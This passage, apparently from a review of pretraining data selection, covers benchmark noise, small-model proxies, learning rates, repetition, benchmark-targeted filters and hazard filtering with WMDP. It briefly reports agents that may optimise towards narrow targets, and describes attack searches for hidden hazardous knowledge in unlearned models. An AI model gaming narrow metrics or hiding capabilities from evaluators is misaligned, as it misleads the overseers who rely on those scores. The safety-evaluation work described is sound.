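The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained on different corpora, and the noise is the standard deviation of a typical model's score across versions saved near the end of training. If the models score between 30% and 36% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6 / 0.5 = 12. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and chance would affect the order of the models much more.

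Across tests, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. FineWeb's developers had chosen their tests on similar grounds. Noise here is the variation in scores between checkpoints of the same run, so measuring it needs no extra training runs. To check this measure, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different text orders. Tests with more variation between runs also had more variation between checkpoints (*R*² of 0.82 and 0.86). ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of training a 1-billion-parameter model, so a one-point lead at the final checkpoint may be due to chance.

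Averaging over checkpoints helps a little. With models of 60 million parameters, it raised decision accuracy on a 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping bad questions can help too. The 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the worst ratios.

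The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with a continuous measure. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of corpora in the same order as the 1B models:

| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
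|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |

On the two mathematics tests, the usual score was no better than a coin toss, because models this small solve hardly any of the problems. The improvement to 90% on Minerva MATH is less useful than it looks because Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same measure to the small and large models. The small models therefore predicted which 1B model would give the correct solutions a higher probability, which may not be the one that solves more problems.

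Magnusson and colleagues judged the large target models by accuracy but the small models by answer probabilities. This made MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute. Predictions for two mathematics tests stayed close to chance unless the target models were also judged by probability.

One of the two best measures in that experiment was the total probability a model gives to all the answer options, right and wrong. This total can't show whether the model knows which option is right. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect exposure to the subject of the test. If so, a corpus can rank first among small models because it has a lot of text resembling the test. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to predict better than either of the two measures.

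### Forecasts from even smaller models

In 2026, Patel and colleagues got better forecasts on the same 25 corpora from models with 4 million to 90 million parameters. They had Llama 3.3 70B write out its reasoning on the test questions, then ran each small model over that text. At each position, they checked whether the token Llama wrote was among the small model's five most likely, giving more weight to common tokens. The small model never has to answer a question, and one too weak to solve a problem may still predict parts of a good solution fairly well.

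This measure reached a decision accuracy above 85%, or fewer than 45 wrong decisions out of 300, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking the corpora by test accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. The measure also beat rBridge, an earlier method that requires the strong model's token probabilities as well as its text.

The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures after seeing the results. No single measure was best for all their purposes. They also tested corpus selection only on multiple-choice questions and 1B target models. A corpus might do well on this measure partly because its text resembles Llama's style of explanation, which would matter if the target model had to do something else.

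### Settings that suit one corpus better than another

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for all 25 corpora at each size, including the 1B targets. Wang and colleagues object that developers don't train large models this way. Once they have chosen a corpus, they tune the learning rate and other settings to suit it. A data team should therefore look for the corpus with the lowest loss after each corpus has had its own best settings:

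best corpus = the *D* with the smallest min over λ of loss(*D*, λ)

Here *D* is a corpus and λ stands for the training settings. A fixed recipe compares all the corpora at the same λ, which may be nearly ideal for one corpus and poor for another.

Wang and colleagues found that a small change in learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the DCLM corpus, one with stricter removal of repetitive text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each version at two similar learning rates that practitioners might easily choose. The original corpus was better at the lower rate, on both validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) and the average of five benchmarks, while the stricter version was better on both measures at the higher rate. The researchers suspect that text with more repetition favours a lower learning rate.

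DCLM-Baseline, RedPajama and C4 stayed in the same order when Li and colleagues changed the settings, but those corpora differ much more than two versions of DCLM do. A fixed recipe is probably good enough to tell a good corpus from a poor one, but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

Tuning the settings for every candidate would solve the problem but would take many more runs. Wang and colleagues instead recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Their explanation starts from a single training step. With η for the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

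change in loss ≈ −η × *a* + ½ × η² × *c*

Here *a* measures how much a step that improves the model on the training text also improves it on the validation text, and *c* measures how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose corpus A has *a* = 1.0 and *c* = 10, and corpus B has *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 4. At a learning rate η of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and a step on B lowers it by 0.0078, so A ranks first. At 0.1, the reductions are 0.05 for A and 0.06 for B, so B ranks first. When η is tiny, the η² term, which contains *c*, is negligible and the ranking depends only on *a*.

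This explains why a tiny learning rate gives a stable ranking, but not why that ranking should match the ranking from large, tuned models. Wang and colleagues support that claim mostly with experiments. For a given small model, the losses at a tiny learning rate closely tracked the best losses it could reach after tuning. The rankings at tiny learning rates also hardly changed with model size. They proved a related result for random-feature models, simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide model. This result extends to the Transformers that developers train only by analogy.

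The main test used 23 corpora: ten mixtures based on the Pile (an older collection of text from many sources), three well-known web corpora, six blends of higher-scoring and lower-scoring web text, and four versions of DCLM with different rules for repetition. The researchers tuned the target models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and target models was below 0.75. With learning rates under 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models.

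If the scores are roughly normally distributed, rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. Across the 253 possible pairs of 23 corpora, wrong decisions would fall from about 55 to about 30. The standard result of about 78% is close to DataDecide's 80%, even though Wang and colleagues tuned their targets and Magnusson and colleagues didn't.

Using a tiny learning rate makes the choice of validation text more important because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the ranking then mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. They measured loss mainly on the Pile, which also supplied ten of their corpora. Agreement between small and large models improved on most of the benchmarks too, so the method does more than detect Pile-like text. But a developer who validates on unsuitable text will get a stable ranking that mostly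 reflects similarity to that text.

### When the filtered text runs out

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, no model was trained on the same text twice. Large runs on strictly filtered corpora often have to repeat text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a comparison run of 28 billion tokens uses about 2% of it, while a run as long as Llama 3 8B's would go through it more than 11 times. A small run without repetition doesn't measure how much a model still learns on the eleventh pass.

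Researchers first showed with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, that a filter's advantage can reverse as training gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared a set of 128 million captioned images with the roughly 10% of them that a popular filter keeps. When models were trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data led by 7.5 points on an average of 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million, the unfiltered data was better. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each image more than 30 times, while one trained on the unfiltered data had seen each image three or four times.

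They modelled the value of an example as decaying by half after a fixed number of repeats:

value after *k* repeats = original value × (1/2)^(*k*/τ)

With a half-life of 5 repeats, an example has a quarter of its original value after 10. A worse example that the model has never seen may then be more useful. The best threshold on the same score also depended on training length, from keeping the top 10–20% for the shortest runs to keeping 40% for the longest. The exact training length at which a looser threshold becomes better shouldn't carry over to language models, since CLIP learns by comparing examples with each other and normally trains for many more passes over its data.

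For language models, the crossing depends on the settings as well. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb reproduction from which it was filtered, which is about ten times as large. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and varied how much of that was repetition. The scores are on CORE:

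| Passes over the text | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With default settings, ten passes over a tenth of the text scored 6.1 points lower than one pass over fresh text. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that loss. With this adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over RefinedWeb at every budget tested. Without it, DCLM-Baseline could fall behind when there was too little unique text. This is another form of Wang and colleagues' objection, because settings tuned for fresh text put the stricter filter at a disadvantage as soon as text is repeated.

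A developer could make a small run repeat its text as often as the large run will. A run of 28 billion tokens would need a random sample of about 2.5 billion tokens to imitate 11 passes over FineWeb-Edu. The match would be imperfect because sampling also reduces the number of duplicates of each page. Wang and colleagues describe how to design small runs for repeated text as an open problem.

### Larger models and looser filters

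Repetition isn't the only reason why the best threshold changes. Researchers at Apple, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), compared four thresholds of one filter with no repetition at all. Keeping the top 3% of the text was best below about 10²¹ operations and keeping 10% was best around 10²². Their fitted curves put the best share at 30% beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend as

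best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

where *C* is the training compute. At DCLM's 7B-1x scale, this gives 11%, close to the 10% that Li and colleagues found best with a different filter. The largest runs behind the curves used 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. The formula also assumes that model size and training length grow together. When the researchers kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, the best threshold changed much more slowly. It seems that larger models get more out of mediocre text, and if so, a small model will tend to favour a filter that is too strict for its target.

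Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute, training on unfiltered text works best. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample for as long as training helped. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on four of the five filtered versions, and more training showed no sign of changing that. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions.

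The comparison put strict filters at a disadvantage. The DCLM-Baseline version kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat it about 700 times. Fang and colleagues tested far less repetition and gave the looser corpus only one pass, which is why their results favour filtering. They expect the looser corpus to do better when text is much scarcer than compute, which is the situation Mohri and colleagues studied.

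The reversal also comes later as the pool grows. A 1B model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text kept by RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that the reversal would come near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the exact figure is very uncertain. Even if it is 100 times too high, removing all filters would still be a mistake for today's models.

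## Choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores

The experiments so far mostly used test scores to compare finished filters. A team can also use the scores to build a filter. To do this, it needs a set of tests and a way to estimate which documents would raise the scores on them, but no prior idea of what good text looks like.

In practice the two uses overlap. Li and colleagues used test scores to choose the positive examples for their fastText classifier, so the tests influenced DCLM-Baseline even though the classifier wasn't trained on any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that every method of selecting data has a target, often an implicit one. The more directly the scores determine the choice of text, the greater the risk that a filter raises those scores without improving much else.

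### The best subset

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, state the goal as an optimisation problem. Given a pool of documents *P*, a fixed recipe *R* and a set of target tests *T*, find the subset *S* of *k* documents that minimises

*L*(*S*) = average over test examples *x* in *T* of loss(*x*, *R*(*S*))

Here *R*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and the loss is computed only on the correct answer to *x*. The average is also taken over the randomness of training.

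Researchers can measure *L*(*S*) for one subset by training a model on it, but finding the best subset this way would take a training run for every possible subset. There are 17 trillion ways to choose just 10 documents from 100. Engstrom and colleagues selected from 217 million stretches of web text, and the number of ways to keep a tenth of those has about 30 million digits. No simple formula gives a large model's loss as a function of its training text either, so every practical method replaces *L*(*S*) with something easier to calculate.

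### Scoring documents without a training run for each

Engstrom and colleagues assume that each document changes the test loss by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the training text:

predicted loss on *x* = sum of θ(*x*, *i*) over all documents *i* in *S*

The lower θ(*x*, *i*) is, the more document *i* helps with test example *x*. Once the θ values are known, the researchers only have to average them over the target examples for each document and keep the *k* documents with the lowest averages. Getting the θ values is harder. The researchers estimated them from the gradients of four models with 125 million parameters, which show how each document would adjust those models' parameters during training. They tried this on four target tests, one at a time. On each, a 125M model trained on the selected text matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text with ten times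 the compute.

The selected text often looked bad to a human reader. For SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, the top choices included a rambling advertisement for leather sofas and a garbled dictionary entry. Two older methods select text that resembles the test. They picked encyclopaedic prose, but models trained on it did no better on SQuAD than models trained on random text.

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, turn the question round. They ask how training on the tests would change the loss on a document, which is much easier to measure. Bayes' rule justifies the swap. If *D* is the test material,

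log Pr(*D* | *S*) = log Pr(*S* | *D*) − log Pr(*S*) + log Pr(*D*)

The last term is the same for every *S*, so the best *S* is the one whose probability rises most once the test material is known. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimate the other two terms with two small models. One learns from ordinary web text. The other is a copy of it, fine-tuned on questions and correct answers from the tests' training sets. Each document gets the score

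score = loss under the fine-tuned copy − loss under the original

and the filter keeps the documents with the lowest scores. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a page about why ice floats from 3.1 to 2.9, and raises the loss on a hotel listing from 2.4 to 2.5. The scores are −0.2 and +0.1, so the filter keeps the page about ice, although both models predict the hotel listing better.

CoLoR-Filter used two 150-million-parameter models to choose training text for eight target tests. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen text matched a model trained on 25 billion random tokens, using about an eleventh of the data. The reduction in compute is smaller because both small models must score every candidate document. When the filter kept one document in 16, scoring and training together took about 38% as much compute as training on the random text.

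Both methods score documents one at a time. If a pool has ten near-copies of a useful page, all ten score about equally well, so a developer should remove duplicates first.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, avoid training language models altogether when they select text. They took 90 public models and measured each one's loss on text from 9,841 websites and its error rate on the target tests. If the models that do well on the tests also tend to predict a particular site well, that site probably has useful text. For site *j*, the strength of the relation is

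γ(*j*) = sum over all pairs of models *k*, *l* of sign(*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ) × (rankⱼ(*k*) − rankⱼ(*l*))

Here *y* is a model's error rate, and rankⱼ(*k*) is model *k*'s position in a list of the models from lowest to highest loss on site *j*. A pair of models adds to the total when the one with fewer errors also has the lower loss. Larger models tend to have fewer errors and lower loss, so how a site's γ ranks against the others matters more than whether it is positive. The method takes all the text from the site with the highest γ, then from the next, until it has enough. A fastText classifier then learns to recognise the chosen text, so that it can filter individual pages.

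In tests on 160M models, the correlation method had an average rank of 1.75 (1 is best) across eight tests, against 3.75 for DCLM's classifier with its English-language filter. Four of those tests were in other languages, which put the English filter at a disadvantage. When the researchers matched the language filter to each test, DCLM's classifier came out ahead, with an average rank of 1.375. Their later, preregistered experiments are more informative. These used DCLM's 22 CORE tests and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The correlation method beat DCLM's classifier on DCLM's raw pool, by a margin that grew with model size, but gave no benefit on a pool that was already heavily filtered.

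### Selecting text that resembles the tests

All three of those methods date from 2024. In 2025, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduced a more direct one, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It uses an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The method embeds more than 14,000 examples from the tests' training sets and 10 million web documents, then ranks the documents by their similarity to each example. A document's score depends only on its best position in any of these rankings:

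score(*d*) = max over test examples *i* of *v*(*r*(*i*, *d*))

where *r*(*i*, *d*) is the rank of document *d* for example *i*, and *v* is higher for better ranks. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% and then filters the whole pool. Taking the maximum means that a document very close to one question beats a document loosely related to many. When the researchers rewarded average relevance instead, the trained model's average on ten standard tests fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

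In the largest runs, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, BETR scored 66.5 on the ten tests, compared with 64.8 for DCLM's classifier and 63.3 for unfiltered text.

This success seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that text resembling the tests was often no better than random text. One reason may be that their two comparison methods matched words and short word sequences against the test set as a whole, while BETR compares meanings, one example at a time. When BETR's developers instead trained a fastText classifier to tell test examples from web pages, the average dropped to 59.7, still well above the 56.0 for unfiltered text, so the measure of similarity can't be the whole explanation. BETR's developers also used different tests and models several times larger than Engstrom and colleagues did.

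### Agents that write the filter

By 2026, researchers were handing the search itself to agents, language models that write and run code and revise it in response to the results. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro write programs that select documents by features such as length, repetition, topic and perplexity. For each program, the system trained four 125M models on a sample of the selected text and gave the agent their average result, and the agent then wrote a new program. After 1,200 programs, Meng and colleagues took the one with the best CORE score and used it to select text for larger models. The table gives CORE in percent, averaged over three runs:

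| Parameters | Random selection | DCLM's classifier | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 286 million | 14.0 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| 537 million | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 897 million | 23.6 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 26.1 | 24.7 | 27.3 |

The program clearly did better than DCLM's classifier at the two largest sizes. Its lead over random selection is less certain. It was 1.2 points ahead at 1.3 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 0.8, and behind at 537 million. Another program, optimised by the agents for loss on held-out text, no longer beat random selection on that measure at 897 million parameters or above. The pool was ClimbMix, a corpus that Nvidia had already filtered and rebalanced, so there may have been little left to gain, as in Thrush and colleagues' filtered pool. The winning programs fill between a third and a half of their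 quota with random documents.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave agents the related job of choosing 10,000 of 665,000 image-and-text examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. With ten attempts per session, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 33.7 on eight tests, about the same as the best published method tested (33.6). The agents mostly adjusted how much they took from each data source. When Kang and colleagues required Claude Code to adapt a published method at every step, its best session reached 34.9, but the average over sessions rose only to 34.0.

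The search and the final score used the same eight tests, and picking the best of several attempts raises a score by itself. Ten random selections averaged 31.9, and the best of them scored 32.5. Luck could therefore account for about 0.6 of Claude Code's 1.8-point lead over the random average. The AutoData winner came from far more candidates, which is a good reason to look at its results on larger models and ignore the 125M row. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may optimise towards narrow targets and recommend held-out evaluations.

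### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

Aiming at a single test produces a specialist. BETR's developers built a separate corpus for each of their ten tests and trained a 7B model on 140 billion tokens of each. Here are three of those models, and one trained on text chosen for all ten tests together:

| Test that the filter aimed at | ARC Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
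| HellaSwag (text completion) | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

The model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scored barely above chance on MMLU. Aiming at all ten tests avoided most of these losses, but it had a cost elsewhere. The longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens included 39 further tests, from DCLM's evaluation suite, that don't overlap with the ten:

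| How the text was selected | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The scores on the 39 tests make the corpus aimed at the ten look somewhat worse than it is, because one of its rivals was aimed directly at the 39 and Li and colleagues chose the other partly by its scores on the suite containing those 39. On the ten standard tests, which allow a cleaner estimate, aiming at the ten gained 3.2 points over unfiltered text, and aiming at the other 39 gained 1.7. So about half of the gain was available without aiming at the ten tests. The 1.7-point gain was uneven, with MMLU up by 8.5 points and HellaSwag down by 2.2.

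DsDm showed a similar pattern. Engstrom and colleagues chose training text to improve scores on SQuAD, quiz clues from the television show *Jeopardy!*, and LAMBADA, in which the model completes a passage. On 15 other tests, their 1.3B model averaged 38.3%, against 36.3% for a model trained on random text, and matched a larger model trained with twice the compute. All of the gain came from six tests of reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and *Jeopardy!*. The average on the other nine fell by 0.2 points.

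The evidence for CoLoR-Filter is weaker. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared training on 2.5 billion selected tokens with training on 25 billion random ones, using six tests outside their target set. The model trained on selected text scored about the same on Social IQa (42.7 against 42.9) and lower on COPA, a test of cause and effect (65.8 against 69.2). Scoring that close with a tenth of the data suggests some general benefit, but comparing equal amounts of text would have tested this better.

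Choosing training text to improve a model's score on one test therefore also improves its scores on other tests, mostly related ones, but it can lower its scores on unrelated tests.

### Copied test questions

A filter that favours text resembling a test might also collect pages that contain the test's questions, which the model could then memorise. To check DCLM-Baseline for this, Li and colleagues flagged pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag along with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching strings, and trained 7B models on 276 billion tokens of the cleaned text. The MMLU score was 52.7 with the strings removed, compared with 51.8 without the removal, and the HellaSwag score was 78.4, compared with 77.9. Copied questions are therefore unlikely to explain DCLM-Baseline's high scores on these two tests.

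They retrained for only two of their 53 tests, and string matching misses reworded questions. Many of the flagged passages were false positives, so the number of flagged pages is a poor estimate of the number of copies. This doesn't weaken the main result, because deleting too much text would be more likely to lower a score than to raise it. The small increases are probably random variation between training runs.

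Test contamination is a greater concern for BETR because it selects text that resembles benchmark questions. Removing text that overlapped with the test sets changed the average score from 62.5 to 62.3. Selecting text that resembled the benchmarks' test sets instead of their training sets gave an average of 62.4.

These checks rule out a large effect from copying but not narrow targeting, because a corpus with no test questions can still consist mostly of text that matches the tests' subjects and style. With hazard filters, the problem is reversed, since removing text that resembles a test may lower a model's score without removing the ability being tested.

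### What a quality classifier selects

DCLM's classifier never saw the tests, so one might expect it to pick out text that is good in some more general sense. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, doubt this. They studied classifiers that learn to separate a small trusted set from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document *x* the score

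*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x* in the trusted set) / (*p*(*x* in the trusted set) + *p*(*x* on the web))

where each *p* is the probability of such a document in that source. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A common kind of web page can therefore score badly even if the trusted set has plenty of pages like it.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350M-parameter models on text from increasingly strict filters. Accuracy on ARC Easy generally rose with strictness. If the filters worked by finding text similar to the trusted set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set. With most trusted sets, predictions improved only up to a certain strictness and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

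To explain this, the researchers divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring tenths and rose sharply on the lowest. In effect, the classifier had filtered the trusted set as well as the web, and the tenths it scored highest happened to be the closest to ARC Easy's questions.

The paper also proposes a definition of quality that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Clean text is better than dirty text if

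loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

Corpora with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test when compared with corpora that had more, but text that a quality classifier had scored highly did not reliably pass when compared with lower-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering with a quality classifier "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

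That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A developer who removes advertising doesn't need a model that predicts advertising well, so a filter can fail the proposed test and still produce a more capable model. Most of the experiments also measured ability with ARC Easy alone, so they can't establish whether the gains were narrow. They do make it hard to treat a classifier's score as a measure of quality in itself. The paper recommends using filters to remove bad text rather than to find a tiny "golden" subset. That advice is compatible with broad gains, since a model has little to learn from gibberish whatever the test.

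### Broad sets of tests as a defence

Researchers usually guard against narrow gains by using many different tests. In an average of 22 tests, a 10-point gain on one test adds less than half a point, so a filter that suits only one test barely raises the average. BETR's developers found more direct evidence for using many tests when they increased the number their filter aimed at. Scores on the ten held-out tests stayed flat from one target test to five, then rose steadily. With all 39, the average was 60.9. Aiming at the examples used to train DCLM's classifier gave 60.2, and aiming at English Wikipedia gave 55.9, no better than unfiltered text.

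The defence is weaker when the tests have a lot in common. DsDm's average gain on 15 tests came entirely from six related ones. A filter that keeps more question-and-answer text could raise dozens of multiple-choice scores at once, which may explain part of DCLM-Baseline's lead on MMLU. Question-answering tests also miss some harms, such as the worse predictions of tweets by the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. A developer who uses test scores to build a filter should therefore hold out some measurements that differ in format and subject from the tests used to build it.

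## Turning the comparison to hazardous knowledge

A quality filter works if the trained model scores higher. A hazard filter works if the model scores lower on one subject, the forget domain, and about the same on the subjects it should keep, the retain domain. With *P* for the pool of documents, *R* for the fixed recipe and *F* for the filter, as before, the comparison now gives two numbers:

drop(*F*) = forget score of *R*(*P*) − forget score of *R*(*F*(*P*))

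cost(*F*) = retain score of *R*(*P*) − retain score of *R*(*F*(*P*))

The developer wants a large drop at a cost close to zero. Both formulas contain *R*(*P*), a model trained on the unfiltered text, so the developer must also train a model on the hazardous material to measure the filter.

The drop in hazard score means little unless we also know how much the model's other abilities declined, because anything that damages a model will lower its hazard score. The WMDP paper tested several methods of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on biological hazards from 65.5% to 59.5%. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2% and a rating of its conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, so the method was not the modest success that the hazard score alone would have suggested.

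A stricter threshold usually removes more hazardous knowledge but also more of the other knowledge, so it makes sense to compare two filters at thresholds where they lose the same amount of other knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses this trade-off to compare filtering with a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to a set of parameters and then erases them. In a test on Wikipedia with biology as the knowledge to remove, the erasing method kept more of the other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology.

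### WMDP and its stand-in questions

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it, with the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, in a leading role. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its main purpose was to test unlearning, and researchers later adopted it to test filters.

Li and colleagues wanted questions that test stand-in knowledge rather than the dangerous facts themselves, so they first described how an attack might proceed. For biology, the stages are the idea, design, construction, testing and release. They then wrote four-option questions based on those stages, favouring offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, which a model should keep. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged sensitive questions for removal, and outside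 lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

The first version of the paper reports 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry). The released set and the version that Li and colleagues published at a conference later in 2024 have 3,668. A notice in the project's code repository, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, explains most of the difference: in April 2024 the team removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently and some biology questions with too little potential for misuse. The biology part now has 1,273 questions, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

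Whether the stand-in works can be partly tested. While writing the test, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tried these on two models before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models and one unlearning method. A filter removes documents one at a time, so it could catch the papers behind the public questions and miss a page with more dangerous information. Each new filter would have to be checked for a similar drop on the private questions, which outsiders can't do.

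Researchers can avoid the stand-in problem by removing a harmless subject and testing for it directly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medicine in *DETER*. They measured loss on held-out medical papers for the forget domain, and used held-out general text and ordinary tests for the retain domain. However, any conclusion about weapons then rests on an analogy with medicine.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

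A test score records what a model did with one set of prompts, and the model may be able to do more with better ones. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

ability = score + *h*, where *h* ≥ 0

and *h* is the ability that the test failed to bring out. For a quality filter, *h* does no harm. A developer whose model scores 60% can say that it is capable of at least 60%, and if someone finds a better prompt, so much the better. The developer of a hazard filter wants to say that the model is capable of no more than its score, which is false whenever *h* is above zero. An attacker can also choose the prompts, so the relevant quantity is

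worst case = max over elicitation methods *e* of scoreₑ(*R*(*F*(*P*)))

Elicitation means any method of getting a model to show what it can do. Researchers can try only some of these methods, so their highest result is a lower bound on the worst case. O'Brien and colleagues say this about their own attacks.

The measured drop has a related problem:

true drop = measured drop + *h* of the unfiltered model − *h* of the filtered model

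Suppose filtering lowers the score from 50% to 30%. If the test understates both models' ability by 5 points, the true drop is 20 points. If it understates only the filtered model's ability, by 15 points, the true drop is 5 points. This could happen if the filter removed text that teaches a model to handle the question format. A quality filter's measured gain can mislead in the same way, as DCLM-Baseline's lead on MMLU probably did. But a developer misled about a quality filter still gets a model that can do what it did on the test, while a developer who overestimates a hazard filter may release a dangerous model.

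When Li and colleagues infer missing knowledge from a low WMDP score, they treat the score as an upper bound on what the model knows. They did look for hidden knowledge in their unlearned models. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would make a 34-billion-parameter model answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had still failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one. They concede that their unlearning method doesn't prevent a model from relearning the material. Each failed attempt to find hidden knowledge makes a large *h* less likely, but no number of them can show that *h* is zero.

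The claim that a filter causes no loss of wanted knowledge also rests on researchers looking for a loss and not finding one. That claim is only as reliable as the retain tests, which will miss a real loss if they are noisy or cover distant subjects.

### How Deep Ignorance set up the comparison

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran a large public version of this comparison in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They faced a problem that quality filters don't raise, because small models often score at chance on multiple-choice questions and a filter can't lower a score that is already at chance. They therefore trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which was enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

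The first 500 billion tokens came from a deduplicated version of DCLM's web corpus. The last 50 billion were used in a final phase, in which developers reset the learning rate and use a richer mixture of text. Here, the mixture was half web text, 23% scientific papers, 20% instructions and answers, and 7% Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would have more hazardous knowledge and filtering could make a larger difference.

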